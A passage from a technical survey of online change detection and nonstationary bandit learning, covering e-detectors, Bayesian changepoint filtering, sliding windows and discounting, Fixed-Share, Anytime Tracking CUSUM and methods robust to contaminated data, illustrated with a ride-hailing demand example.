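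Suppose demand rises from 10 to 15. The old counts increase the wealth of the bets against a constant mean of 15, and the recent counts increase the wealth of the bets against 10. A constant mean of 12 fits neither part well, but it fits the two together better than 10 or 15 would. The alarm can sound only when the data rule out every constant mean, so detecting a change requires enough observations from before it, as in the GLR scan.

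If the change comes late enough, the delay is approximately log(1/α)/D, where D is the KL divergence between the actual new and old distributions. This is the same first-order delay as with known distributions. Saha and Ramdas prove this result under technical conditions on the family. Some of their simpler detectors have a smaller constant in place of D, so they are slower.

They also construct a version that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to α. It gives the bet that starts with observation j a weight πⱼ, and the weights sum to at most 1. Bets that start late have less initial wealth, so a change after observation ν takes longer to detect, with an added delay of order (log ν)/D. Under this stricter limit, early changes can be impossible to detect reliably. If α is one in a million and a shift of one standard deviation comes after five observations, a detector that meets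 the limit has at most a 23% chance of ever raising an alarm.

In simulations with Gaussian data, a change after 500 observations and a target run length of 1,000, the average delay was 17.3 observations for a shift of one standard deviation and 5.2 for a shift of two. Saha and Ramdas compared this with the method in Shekhar and Ramdas's *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (2023), which starts a new running confidence interval at every observation and raises an alarm when the intervals have no value in common. That method's average delays were 28.5 and 6.3. The first-order formula gives 13.8 and 3.5, so it underestimates the delay even for this easy problem.

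The formula was further off when the data were zeros and ones and the chance of a one rose from 0.3 to 0.5. With 1/α = 100,000 and about 3,500 old observations, it predicts a delay of 132, but the median delay was 314. Part of the gap comes from using a simplified statistic that reacts more slowly than the full one. Allowing for the limited number of old observations raises the predicted delay to 245. The exact method also needs as much computation as a full scan, since it updates every earlier bet at each observation, and it must search over the candidate distributions as well.

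### Tracking the time since the last change

A learner may not need an alarm if it can assign a probability to each possible time of the last change. In *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007), Adams and MacKay update these probabilities after each observation. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) credits Fearnhead and Liu with deriving the same method independently in 2007.

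The run length rₜ is the number of observations since the last change. Adams and MacKay assume that a run ends with probability H after each observation, so runs last 1/H observations on average. They also allow H to depend on the length of the run. Observations within a run are independent, and each run's mean is drawn from a prior distribution.

Let p(r) be the probability of run length r before the new observation x, and let q(x | r) be the probability density of x given the last r observations. The update is

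- new weight of r + 1: p(r) · q(x | r) · (1 − H)
- new weight of 0: H · Σᵣ p(r) · q(x | r)

Dividing by the total makes the weights sum to 1.

Suppose the company expects a change every 100 slots, so H = 0.01. Counts scatter around the current mean with a standard deviation of 5, and each new mean has a Gaussian prior centred on 15 with a standard deviation of 10. The company observes counts of 10, 12, 30 and 28, and a run begins with the first.

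| After count | r = 0 | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 3 | r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 99.0% | | | |
| 12 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 98.4% | | |
| 30 | 1.0% | 20.2% | 1.7% | 77.2% | |
| 28 | 1.0% | 0.8% | 54.8% | 2.3% | 41.1% |

Before the third count, the two-slot run predicts about 11.4 with a standard deviation of 6.0, while a new run predicts 15 with a standard deviation of 11.2. The third count is 30, which is about 26 times as probable under the new run. This raises the new run's probability from 1% to about 20%. The fourth count is close to the third, which makes a new run of two slots the most probable explanation.

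The prediction for the next slot is a weighted average over all run lengths. The prediction is 27.4 if a new run began and has lasted two slots, and 19.7 if a single run has lasted four. The weighted average is about 24, and the company can use it to position its drivers without deciding whether demand has changed.

If it does need an alarm, it shouldn't use the probability that r = 0, which stays at H whatever the data are. Under the update rule, r = 0 means that the next count will start a new run, so no count from that run has arrived yet. A more useful alarm would go off when the total probability of short runs passes some level.

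### The assumed change rate

The result depends heavily on H. For the same four counts, the probability that the last two form a new run is

| Expected slots between changes | New run of two slots | No change so far |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78% | 5% |
| 100 | 55% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 12% | 88% |

Assuming that changes are ten times rarer has much the same effect as raising CUSUM's threshold by log 10, or 2.3. More data can overcome a poor choice of H, but the delay or the number of false alarms will differ from what the company intended. A very wide prior for the means also increases the evidence needed to detect a change, because it spreads a new run's first prediction over many values.

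Adams and MacKay tested the filter on three records: 4,050 measurements from the drilling of a well, three years of daily stock returns, and British coal-mining disasters from 1851 to 1962. They assumed an average gap between changes of 250 observations for the drilling and stock data and 1,000 weeks for the disasters. In the drilling data, the run length dropped where the mean visibly jumped. They compared the results with the data and with historical events by eye and did not report false-alarm rates or detection delays, so the tests show that the filter can handle different kinds of data but not how reliably it detects changes.

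The number of possible run lengths grows by one with each observation. Adams and MacKay suggest dropping the longest ones once their combined probability falls below a threshold such as 0.0001, which keeps the average work per observation roughly proportional to the expected run length. In *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detector achieves Optimal Detection Delay*, Alami, Maillard and Féraud (2020) prune the filter and restart it after each detection. They prove high-probability bounds on its false alarms and detection delay, and show that the delay is asymptotically the shortest possible.

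### Comparing assumptions and delays

The methods differ mainly in what the learner must know in advance.

| Method | Needed in advance | False-alarm guarantee | Work at observation n |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLR scan | Independent data, a bound on their scatter | Chance of any false alarm at most α | n − 1 comparisons |
| E-detector for a rise in the mean | An upper limit on the old mean, a lower limit on the data | Average run length at least 1/α | One update per value of λ |
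| E-detector of Saha and Ramdas | A family containing both distributions | Either of the above | About n updates and a search over the family |
| Bayesian filter of Adams and MacKay | A model of the data, a prior, the change rate | None if the model or prior is wrong | One update per run length kept |

Shin and colleagues simulated tosses of a coin whose chance of heads rises from 0.5 to 0.6. They placed the change after 0, 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 tosses and repeated each simulation 5,000 times. Both methods they compared used thresholds chosen by simulation to give exactly the target run length of 500. The longest average delay across these change times was 91.3 tosses for CUSUM, which was given both probabilities, and 123.7 tosses, about a third more, for a GLR scan given only the old one.

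The e-detector used the threshold of 1/α without any adjustment and still had the fewest false alarms in most cases. For changes near toss 500, its average delay was also shorter than CUSUM's. CUSUM's optimality concerns only the worst case, so this result doesn't contradict it. By toss 500 the e-detector has started hundreds of bets, and their combined wealth puts it closer to the threshold when the change comes.

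## Discounts, windows and restarts

Whether a passive or an active method is better depends on how much error each makes over a whole run. Suppose every round yields one observation with variance σ², and the learner predicts each round's mean from the earlier observations. Its total squared error over T rounds is also its dynamic regret, since a predictor given every mean would make no error. Gafni and colleagues argue that squared error suits the ride-hailing company, whose losses from having too many or too few drivers grow roughly with the square of the error in estimated demand.

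There are three standard estimators:

- A discounted average multiplies the weight of every old observation by a factor β < 1 in each round.
- A sliding window averages the last w observations and ignores the rest.
- A restarting estimator averages everything since the last restart, which comes either on a schedule or after an alarm.

With β = 0.98, an observation loses half its weight every 34 rounds, and the discounted average is as noisy as a plain average of (1 + β)/(1 − β) = 99 observations. After a change, its bias shrinks by 2% per round but never reaches zero, whereas a window has no bias after w rounds. The learner must store w observations to use a window, but only two running totals to use the discounted average.

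### The best window length

The noise in a window of length w costs σ²/w per round, or Tσ²/w in total. After a jump of size Δ, a window with s new observations is off by Δ(w − s)/w. The squares of these errors, from s = 0 to w − 1, add up to about Δ²w/3. With N changes, each at least w rounds after the last, the total cost is about

Tσ²/w + NΔ²w/3.

A longer window reduces the first term and increases the second. The sum is smallest at

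w = (σ/Δ)·√(3T/N), where it equals 2σΔ·√(NT/3).

The same calculation for the discounted average gives a best β of 1 − (Δ/σ)·√(N/T) and a loss of σΔ·√(NT), about 13% lower than the window's loss.

The learner can decide when to restart by using the likelihood-ratio scan with a 1% limit on false alarms. Let m be the number of observations between the last restart and the change, and n the number since the change. Ignoring noise, the scan raises its alarm when (mn/(m + n))·Δ²/σ² reaches the square of its threshold b. Until then the average is off by Δ·m/(m + n), and the squares of these errors add up to about Δ²·mn/(m + n), which equals σ²b² at the alarm. If the change is detected, the delay therefore adds about σ²b² to the total squared error whatever the size of the jump, because larger jumps cause larger errors for a shorter time. The noise in the new average adds σ²(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …),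 or about σ²(log L + 0.58) over L rounds.

The table compares the costs for four evenly spaced changes with σ = Δ = 1.

| Method | Setting for T = 10,000 | Cost | Setting for T = 1,000,000 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | w = 87 | 231 | w = 866 | 2,309 |
| Discounted average | β = 0.98 | 200 | β = 0.998 | 2,000 |
| Restart after an alarm | none | about 260 | none | about 390 |

At T = 10,000, b² is about 55, so the scan needs about 57 observations to detect each change. The four delays add 220 to the restart's total error, and the noise in the five averages adds 41. The window's total error is slightly lower. At T = 1,000,000, the window's error is almost six times the restart's because it grows with √T, while the restart's grows only with log T. The two methods have equal error at about 13,500 rounds.

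This comparison favours the window and the discounted average, because tuning them required knowing T, N and Δ, while the restart required only σ and a false-alarm limit. If the company kept a window of 87 for a million rounds, its total loss would be about 11,600. With jumps of size 3 instead of 1 over 10,000 rounds, the total loss would be about 1,160 with the same window, 693 with a retuned window and 290 with the restart.

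Windows suit drift better than restarts do, because drift has no single time at which to restart. If the mean rises by v per round, the average of the last w observations lags it by about vw/2. With noise variance σ², the sum of the average's variance and squared lag is smallest at w = (2σ²/v²)^(1/3), which is about 27 observations for v = 0.01 and σ = 1.

### Discounted and sliding-window UCB

In a bandit problem, the learner can apply the same estimators to each arm's rewards. Sliding-window UCB, which Garivier and Moulines introduced, uses only the last w rounds. For rewards between 0 and 1, its score in round t is

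x̄ᵢ + √(ξ·log(min(t, w))/nᵢ),

where x̄ᵢ and nᵢ are arm i's average reward and number of plays within the window, and ξ is a constant above 1/2. Discounted UCB, an earlier proposal by Kocsis and Szepesvári, replaces both with discounted versions and has a bonus of 2√(ξ·log n/nᵢ), where n is the sum of the discounted counts of all arms.

Forgetting also changes how much the learner explores. As old plays of an arm leave the window, nᵢ falls and the bonus rises, so the learner returns to the arm. Suppose w = 429, ξ is close to 1/2, and two arms have constant means of 0.6 and 0.4. The arms' scores are equal when the worse arm has about 37 plays in the window. The learner therefore plays the worse arm in about 9% of rounds for as long as it runs, losing about 170 units of reward over 10,000 rounds. Plain UCB would play that arm less and less often.

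Garivier and Moulines prove that the expected number of times sliding-window UCB plays an arm while another is better is at most

C·T·log w/w + N·w + log² w.

C is about 4ξ/Δ² plus a constant, where Δ is the smallest gap between this arm and the best arm over the rounds when this arm is not the best. The bound's first term counts the plays needed to explore again in every window, and its second term counts the rounds after each change in which old rewards may mislead the learner. With w = 2√(T·log T/N), the regret is of order √(N·T·log T). For T = 10,000 and N = 2, this formula gives the window of 429 in the example. Discounted UCB with β = 1 − ¼√(N/T) has regret of order √(NT)·log T. No policy can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T, so with a fixed number of changes both methods are within logarithmic factors of the best possible rate.

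Both settings depend on T and N. If T is unknown but the learner knows how fast N grows, it can retune whenever the number of rounds doubles. If changes occur at a constant rate, the window should stay constant. At one change per 1,000 rounds, the formula gives a window of 166 rounds, and the regret bound grows in proportion to T.

In the three-armed simulation where plain UCB was slow to leave an arm that had become worse, the discounted and sliding-window versions did almost equally well, and both wasted much less time around the changes than plain UCB. Garivier and Moulines had chosen the settings to suit the horizon and the number of changes. In a second simulation, one arm's chance of a reward moved smoothly between 0.1 and 0.9 while the other's stayed at 0.5. The two methods again tracked the better arm, although their proofs cover only abrupt changes. EXP3.S, the bandit version of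 an algorithm called Fixed-Share, had higher regret than both in each simulation.

### Forgetting in the weights of experts

Fixed-Share applies forgetting to the learner's trust in its advisers. It comes from Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, who wanted to predict almost as well as a rival that switches between experts. An expert is any source of predictions, such as a forecaster or an average with a particular window. The learner gives each of K experts a weight pᵢ and sees every expert's loss ℓᵢ after each round, which is more than a bandit learner sees. It then updates the weights in two steps:

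1. vᵢ = pᵢ·e^(−ηℓᵢ) / Σⱼ pⱼ·e^(−ηℓⱼ)
2. new pᵢ = (1 − ε)·vᵢ + ε/K

The first step shifts weight towards experts with small losses, at a speed set by the learning rate η. The second takes a fraction ε of all weight and distributes it equally among all experts. *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019) shows that in the original version, each expert shares its fraction only with the others. With ε = 0 the learner never forgets, and with ε = 1 it ignores the losses and keeps equal weights.

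Suppose expert A has a loss of 0 and expert B a loss of 1 in each of 100 rounds, and then they swap. With η = 0.5 and no sharing, B's weight falls to about 2·10⁻²² and takes another 100 rounds to equal A's. With ε = 0.01, sharing keeps B's weight at about 1.3%, and it passes 50% eight rounds after the swap. Sharing gives every expert a weight of at least ε/K, which limits how far past losses can lower it.

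Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, prove a bound for losses between 0 and 1. In any round, the learner's expected loss exceeds expert i's by at most (1/η)·log(vᵢ/pᵢ) + η/8. Adding this up for the experts that the rival uses, most of the logarithms cancel. What remains is log K for the initial weight, log(1/(1 − ε)) for each round in which the rival keeps its expert and sharing reduces that expert's weight, and log(K/ε) for each switch, because the new expert starts with a weight of at least ε/K. Against a rival with N switches, the total extra loss is at most

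(1/η)·[log K + N·log(K/ε) + (T − 1 − N)·log(1/(1 − ε))] + ηT/8.

For ten experts, four switches and 10,000 rounds, ε = 0.0004 and η = 0.19 give a bound of 484, or about 0.05 per round. The bound is much smaller for the logarithmic loss, where an expert's loss is −log of the probability it gave to the outcome, because the learner can set η = 1 and the term ηT/8 drops out of the bound. For the original version, a formula in *A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret* (Adamskiy, 2014) gives a bound of 46.

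The best ε is close to N/T, so Fixed-Share also needs to be tuned. Bousquet's *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-Line Shifting Algorithms* describes a method that tunes ε automatically. Its extra loss equals that of estimating the probability of a biased coin, but its memory grows in proportion to K·T. Fixed-Share also has no special way to return to an expert that did well earlier. Successors to *Tracking the Best Expert* add a memory for this, and *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory* (2021) proves a better bound than Fixed-Share's for rivals that keep returning to a small set of experts.

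Adamskiy reports that Hazan and Seshadhri's method, which repeatedly restarts a learner and combines the predictions of all the copies, turned out to be Fixed-Share. A learner can also choose how fast to forget by putting weights on experts. In *Cost-Sensitive Online Window Size Selection for Portfolio Management* (2026), the experts are different window lengths. *Nonparametric Learning and Earning with One-Point Feedback under Nonstationarity* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies a shop that sets prices and sees only its own revenue. If the shop knows how much the best price can move in total, it restarts on a schedule tuned to that amount. Otherwise it uses exponential weighting to combine several restart schedules. The analysis assumes that the shop's prices don't influence how the market changes.

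### How a missed change hides the next one

After a missed change, detecting the next one depends on the effective gap, the difference between the new mean and the average of all observations since the last restart.

Suppose demand averages 10 requests per slot for 80 slots and 15 for the next 20, then falls to 5, with a standard deviation of 5. The rise is too short to detect, because the expected value of the scan's squared statistic reaches only 16 and the squared threshold is 37. When demand falls, the reference average is 11, so the scan measures a gap of 6 although the real drop is 10. It then needs 37 new slots to raise an alarm, compared with 11 if all 100 earlier slots had averaged 15.

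Gafni and colleagues, who study this endogenous confounding, note that earlier guarantees for settings with several changes assume each change is large enough and lasts long enough to detect, so the guarantees don't cover a learner that has already missed one. A missed change can also lead to further misses, each adding another mean to the reference average.

But the contamination that hides a change also reduces the error it causes. In the example, the contaminated estimate starts 6 requests from the truth instead of 10. The squared errors until the alarm add up to about 1,000 either way, because the same effective gap determines both the error and the evidence. If demand falls only to 11, which is also the reference average, the learner can't detect the drop, but its estimate is already right. Under squared error, a learner can therefore miss changes without much harm, provided it raises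 an alarm once the evidence is strong.

### Anytime Tracking CUSUM

Gafni and colleagues turn this into an algorithm, Anytime Tracking CUSUM (ATC). In each round it does the following:

1. It computes the scan statistic Z for every possible split since the last restart.
2. If the largest Z reaches the threshold, it restarts and keeps only the latest observation.
3. It predicts the average of all observations since the last restart.

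If the last restart was in round r and L rounds have passed since, the squared threshold is

6·log L + 4·log r + 2·log(1/α) + 3.38.

The first term allows for the growing number of comparisons, and the second makes the criterion for later restarts stricter, so that the expected number of false alarms over the whole run is at most α. The user must supply α and a bound σ on the noise, but not T or N.

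ATC is more cautious than the scan in the earlier table, which had no term for r. In the same example with α = 0.05, ATC would lose about 360 for T = 10,000 and 550 for T = 1,000,000. The tuned window still does better at the shorter horizon and worse at the longer one.

A change of size Δ after m observations can't trigger the alarm, except by chance, if mΔ² is below σ² times the squared threshold. Even if the change is permanent, the resulting bias adds only about mΔ² to the cumulative squared error. With m = 2,000, σ = 1 and Δ = 0.1, that is 20, compared with about 55 for a detectable change.

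### Upper and lower bounds

Gafni and colleagues prove that ATC's expected total squared error is at most of order

σ²(N + 1)·log T + M²N,

where M is the largest difference between any two means. ATC doesn't need to know M. The proof makes no assumption about the size or spacing of the changes.

The proof splits the error into noise and bias. Each stretch between restarts contributes at most about σ²(1 + log T) in noise, and there are at most N + 1 + α stretches on average. For the bias, if a change has happened but ATC has not raised an alarm, either noise has pushed the statistic far below its expected value or the expected statistic is below twice the threshold. The probabilities of the first kind of event add up to at most α over the whole run, and each event adds at most M² to the error. In the second case, the bias adds at most about 4σ² times the squared threshold. This argument uses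 the effective gap throughout, so earlier missed changes don't invalidate it. A separate result shows that, with high probability, contamination reduces the squared signal for the next change by at most a constant times log(L/α_r), where α_r is the false-alarm allowance for that restart.

They also prove that every learner has a worst-case error of at least order

σ²(N + 1)·log(T/(N + 1)).

Any learner that rarely reacts to noise needs about (σ²/Δ²)·log T rounds to adapt to a change, and each of those rounds adds Δ² to its loss. The total loss from the delay is therefore about σ²·log T, whatever the size of the change. Estimating each new mean adds another logarithmic term.

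One bound has log T where the other has log(T/(N + 1)). For T = 10,000, these terms are 9.2 and 7.6 with four changes, and 9.2 and 2.3 with 1,000 changes. Gafni and colleagues conjecture that a learner that knows T and N could close the gap, for example by restarting after at most T/(N + 1) rounds. It is an open question whether a learner that doesn't know T and N could do the same. The logarithmic rates depend on using squared error. For absolute error, Gafni and colleagues state a lower bound of order √(NT).

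### Experiments with Anytime Tracking CUSUM

The main simulation used Gaussian data with σ = 1 and five changes, with means of 0, 2, 0.5, 2.5, −1.5 and 1.5 in turn. The third stretch lasted only ten rounds, to provoke misses. In the 1,200-round run that Gafni and colleagues plot, ATC missed the changes at both ends of this stretch. The average of the data before the second change was still about 1.9, so the jump from 0.5 to 2.5 had an effective gap of only about 0.6. ATC detected the fall to −1.5 near round 900, which had an effective gap of 3.8, for which about five observations should be enough. Averaged over 5,000 runs at each horizon T from 600 to 9,000 rounds, the total error grew in proportion to log T. The error of a faster version, which tests only splits at doubling distances from either end of the data, also grew in proportion to log T, but with a different constant.

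ATC also had a lower error in this environment than both a window of 30 and a discount factor of 0.98. For these jumps and 9,000 rounds, the formulas above give a best window of about 28 but a best discount factor of about 0.94, so a factor of 0.98 discounted old data too slowly. The comparison on Amazon's processor data used the same two settings, which Gafni and colleagues had tuned on other environments. The true means were unknown for this data, so they chose four change-points by hand and used the averages between them instead. This may favour a method that assumes abrupt changes.

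With T/log T changes, about 2,470 in 25,000 rounds, the total error grew almost in proportion to T, as the upper bound allows. With about 1,490 changes in the same number of rounds, it still grew more slowly than T.

The rising threshold is a disadvantage in short runs. With a single early jump from 0 to 0.75 and horizons of 5,000 to 30,000 rounds, a constant threshold of 4.81 had the lowest error at the shorter horizons because it reacted sooner. At longer horizons, its false alarms accumulated and its error exceeded ATC's. A constant threshold may therefore be better when the run is known to be short.

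ATC is also sensitive to the noise bound σ. On the Amazon record, it tracked the mean reliably with σ at 1 or 4. With σ at 0.5, it detected changes in ordinary noise and kept restarting, so its average never settled and its error kept growing.

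## Telling a lasting change from bad data

Even a well-tuned detector can restart unnecessarily if some of its readings are wrong. If a fault in the ride-hailing company's app sends one request 200 times, the next slot shows a huge jump in demand that never happened.

An outlier is a reading far from the others, whatever its cause. Contamination means that a fraction ε of the readings is arbitrary. In the standard model, which goes back to Peter Huber in the 1960s, each reading independently comes from

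Q = (1 − ε)·F + ε·H,

where F is the distribution of good readings and H can be anything. A lasting change is a change in F that persists long enough for new data to be useful. A change in H alone is not one.

A corruption budget limits the total size of the errors, not how often they occur. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025) defines the corruption in a bandit problem as C = Σₜ maxᵢ |r̃ₜ(i) − rₜ(i)|, where rₜ(i) is the true reward of arm i in round t and r̃ₜ(i) is the altered reward.

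### Which rewards count

Suppose arm A has an average reward of 0.6 per round and arm B has 0.5, but for 500 rounds the readings from A average only 0.4. If a faulty meter causes the drop, A's average reward is still 0.6, and a learner that switches to B for those rounds loses 50. If A's average reward has really fallen to 0.4, a learner that stays with A loses 50. The learner sees the same data in both cases. However it divides the 500 rounds between the arms, its losses in the two cases add up to 50, so at least one of them is 25 or more.

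The right response therefore depends on the benchmark. Work on corrupted bandits usually scores the learner on the true rewards, so the learner should ignore the drop. Under dynamic regret, the drop counts as a real change, so the learner should follow it. The word "corruption" alone doesn't show which benchmark applies. *Constrained Online Two-stage Stochastic Optimization* (2023) lists changing distributions as a possible source of corruption and scores its algorithm on the corrupted rewards. Regret on the true rewards and regret on the corrupted rewards differ by at most a multiple of C.

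To tell a change from bad data, the learner needs an assumption about how errors occur. If 5% of readings are arbitrary and errors are independent, the chance that ten given readings are all bad is about one in ten trillion, so ten high readings in a row almost certainly mean a change. But a jammed sensor can produce a hundred bad readings in a row. Li and Yu (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Change Point Detection*, contrast independent errors with a stronger model in which an adversary chooses which readings to spoil. By placing all the bad readings next to a change-point, the adversary can move the apparent time of the change by that many readings. If it can spoil 5% of a week's five-minute readings, it can move the change by about 100 readings, or more than eight hours.

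### Capping the evidence

When a learner uses CUSUM to detect a rise in the mean from 0 to 1 in Gaussian data with variance 1, each reading x adds x − 0.5 to the sum. With a threshold of 9.21, a single reading of 12 adds 11.5 and triggers an alarm. If the learner caps each increment at 1, an alarm takes at least ten readings.

The cap also discards real evidence. It lowers the average increment after the change from 0.5 to 0.30, so with the same threshold the first-order delay rises from 18 readings to 30. But the cap also makes false alarms rarer, so the threshold can be lower. In clean data, a threshold of 6.4 guarantees an average run length of 10,000 and reduces the delay to 21 readings. At that threshold, an alarm takes at least seven readings.

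A single very low reading can reset the sum to zero and delay the detection of a real rise, so the increments need a floor as well as a cap. *Minimax Robust Detection* (2021) credits Huber with proving in 1965 that a test with a clipped likelihood ratio has the best worst-case performance under contamination. For 5% contamination and a shift of 1, his formulas limit each increment to between −0.95 and 0.95, so a cap of 1 is about right.

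Saha and Ramdas (2024), in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, turn Huber's test into a bet against "no change". They clip the ratio f₁/f₀ to lie between two limits c′ and c″, and divide it by

E₀[clipped ratio] + (c″ − c′)·ε,

where E₀ is the average under f₀. This is at least as large as any average that contamination can produce, so the bet never has a favourable expectation while nothing changes. The product of these factors reaches 1/α with probability at most α, even if the adversary chooses each error after seeing the earlier data. Saha and Ramdas suggest using such bets in an e-detector.

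In the example, with a threshold of 10,000, the robust test's first-order delay is about 31 readings if the data after the change are clean, and 40 if 5% of them are extremely low. Plain CUSUM's delay is 18 readings in clean data, but it has no useful guarantee under contamination. As ε shrinks to zero, the robust test's evidence per reading approaches the KL divergence. *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (2026) develops an adaptive version for data with a finite number of possible values.

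If the company has several sensors, it can also require agreement between them. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) describes detectors that run a CUSUM on each sensor and raise an alarm only after L of the CUSUMs have passed the threshold, so fewer than L faulty sensors can't trigger an alarm on their own.

### Robust estimates of the mean

A scan compares averages, and one bad reading can distort an average. Suppose nine slots have counts of 8, 14, 12, 6, 11, 9, 13, 7 and 200, and the app fault caused the 200. The first eight average 10.

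| Estimate | Last count 200 | Last count 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 31.1 | 231.1 |
| Truncated average, counts capped at 25 | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Median of means, three groups of three | 11.3 | 11.3 |
| Catoni estimate, λ = 0.1 | 17.0 | 24.4 |

A truncated average cuts extreme readings back to a limit or drops them. A tighter limit gives bad readings less influence but adds bias. If the limits lie a distance w on either side of the mean, the bias is at most σ²/(4w), or 0.42 requests for σ = 5 and w = 15. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, accepts a similar tradeoff by clipping uncontaminated rewards to reduce the loss from restarts. The total bias over the run is at most of order Q divided by the width of the clipping interval, where Q is an upper bound on the sum of the rewards' variances.

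The median of means divides the readings into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. In the example, the group averages are 11.3, 8.7 and 73.3. The method works as long as fewer than half of the groups contain a bad reading. With five bad readings among 100, the company would need at least 11 groups.

Catoni's estimate is the value μ̂ that solves

Σᵢ φ(λ(Xᵢ − μ̂)) = 0, where φ(x) = sign(x)·log(1 + |x| + x²/2)

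for data with finite variance. Close to zero, φ(x) is nearly x, so ordinary readings count as they would in an average. The pull of a distant reading grows only logarithmically. It never stops growing, though, which is why the estimate rises when the fault gets ten times worse. Fearnhead and Rigaill (2016), in *Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers*, show that among methods that fit the data by minimising a loss, only those with a bounded loss withstand arbitrarily extreme outliers. *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM statistics* (2021) follows this advice in an online detector by capping each reading's squared error.

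Catoni's method suits data in which extreme readings are rare but genuine. Suppose one slot in 20 has 60 requests and the others average 10. Mean demand is then 12.5, but capping each reading at 25 keeps the estimate near 10.75, however much data the company collects. With Catoni's method, the learner lowers λ as data accumulate, so the estimate approaches 12.5.

### The smallest detectable change

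Let f₀ and f₁ be the densities of good readings before and after a change. An adversary hides the change completely if it can find distributions h₀ and h₁ of bad readings such that

(1 − ε)·f₀ + ε·h₀ = (1 − ε)·f₁ + ε·h₁.

Before the change, it puts bad readings where f₁ is larger than f₀, and afterwards where f₀ is larger than f₁. The area by which one density exceeds the other is their total variation distance, TV. The adversary has to fill in (1 − ε)·TV and has a share ε of the readings to do it with, so it succeeds whenever

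TV ≤ ε/(1 − ε).

For two Gaussians with variance 1 and means Δ apart, TV = 2Φ(Δ/2) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With ε = 5%, the limit on TV is 0.0526, which gives Δ = 0.13. The ride-hailing company's request counts have a standard deviation of 5, so a rise of less than about 0.66 requests per slot can be impossible to detect. More data don't help, since the observed distribution is the same before and after the rise.

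The limit is higher if the learner knows only the variance of the good readings, not the shape of their distribution. Li and Yu prove that every method can then fail on shifts smaller than 2√ε standard deviations.

| Contamination | Gaussian readings | Only the variance known |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| 5% | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| 10% | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.89 |

Saha and Ramdas's model also lets the adversary choose which good readings to remove. For Gaussian data at 5%, this doubles the limit to 0.25.

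### Detecting changes in contaminated data

Li and Yu's method searches a complete record for changes. It slides two neighbouring windows of h readings along the data, computes a robust mean in each, and reports the places where the difference between the means peaks above a threshold. The robust mean comes from the shortest interval that contains most of the readings. With high probability, the method finds every change to within 2h readings if each shift exceeds a constant times σ·√max(ε, log n/h), where n is the number of readings, and changes are more than 8h readings apart. The learner also needs to know ε and σ. *Offline Change Detection under Contamination* (2022) criticises the robust mean for setting aside part of the data, because this can hide true changes.

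To test the method, Li and Yu simulated two attacks. The first adds bad readings of −3 to some stretches and +3 to others. With 10% contamination, the overall mean jumps by 0.6 between stretches although the good readings never change. The second hides a real shift by moving the bad readings in the opposite direction, so the overall mean stays constant. Under strong attacks, their method reported fewer false changes than competing methods, and the attacks succeeded against it less often. When the competing methods found the right number of changes, they usually located those changes more accurately than Li and Yu's method did.

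Li and Yu also altered 150 of about 1,400 daily air pollution readings from Beijing. Two other robust methods had detected two changes in the original data, but in the altered data they detected only the artificial change. A version of Li and Yu's method that estimates ε from the data still detected both original changes.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination*, extend this work to data that arrive one reading at a time. Their detector compares robust means of the first s and last s readings for every s up to half the data. It uses medians when s is small and Li and Yu's robust mean when s is larger. With a false-alarm probability of at most α and m readings before the change, the delay has three ranges above the limit of detection:

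- For moderate shifts, it is of order log(m/α)/Δ², as in clean data.
- For larger shifts, it depends on how often good readings are themselves extreme.
- For very large shifts, it is of order log(m/α)/log(1/ε), and a still larger shift doesn't shorten it.

In the last case, the learner must wait until it is implausible that all the new readings are bad. With 5% contamination, the probability that three given readings are all bad is one in 8,000. Tang and colleagues prove that no method can improve on these delays by more than a logarithmic factor. Their detector requires ε and the tail behaviour of the good readings as inputs, and the proofs assume that ε is below 9%.

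### Bandits with heavy-tailed rewards

*Catoni-Style Change Point Detection for Regret Minimization in Non-Stationary Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (Genalti, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) studies piecewise-stationary bandits whose extreme rewards are genuine. The paper assumes only that E|X − μ|^(1+p) ≤ v for some p between 0 and 1, so the variance can be infinite when p < 1.

Their detector uses Shekhar and Ramdas's method of comparing running confidence intervals, with intervals based on Catoni's estimate. With probability at least 1 − 14/T, the delay is at most of order

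v^(1/p) · log T / Δ^((1+p)/p).

Halving the shift makes this bound four times as long with finite variance and eight times as long with p = 1/2. The result also requires at least 68·(1 + 1/p)·log T observations before the change, or about 1,250 observations of a single arm for T = 10,000 and finite variance.

Genalti and colleagues combine the detector with a robust version of UCB and forced exploration. They prove that every learner has a worst-case dynamic regret of at least order (KN)^(p/(1+p))·(vT)^(1/(1+p)), and that their algorithm nearly matches this rate if segments are long enough and changes are not too small. For p = 1/2, regret grows as T^(2/3) instead of √T.

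Genalti and colleagues tested their algorithm in simulations with three arms, 1,500 rounds and six changes. The segments were much too short for the theory to apply, but the algorithm still had lower regret than sliding-window UCB and a detector based on plain averages, even with Gaussian rewards. The researchers attribute this advantage to the median-of-means estimate, which is more stable when data are scarce. They also ran a test based on cryptocurrency prices, but they simulated the rewards from a piecewise-constant fit with heavy-tailed noise, which suits the algorithm.

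### Bandits with a corruption budget

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme introduced bandits with a corruption budget in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018). As *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) explains, they pointed out that a little corruption can make standard algorithms abandon the best arm.

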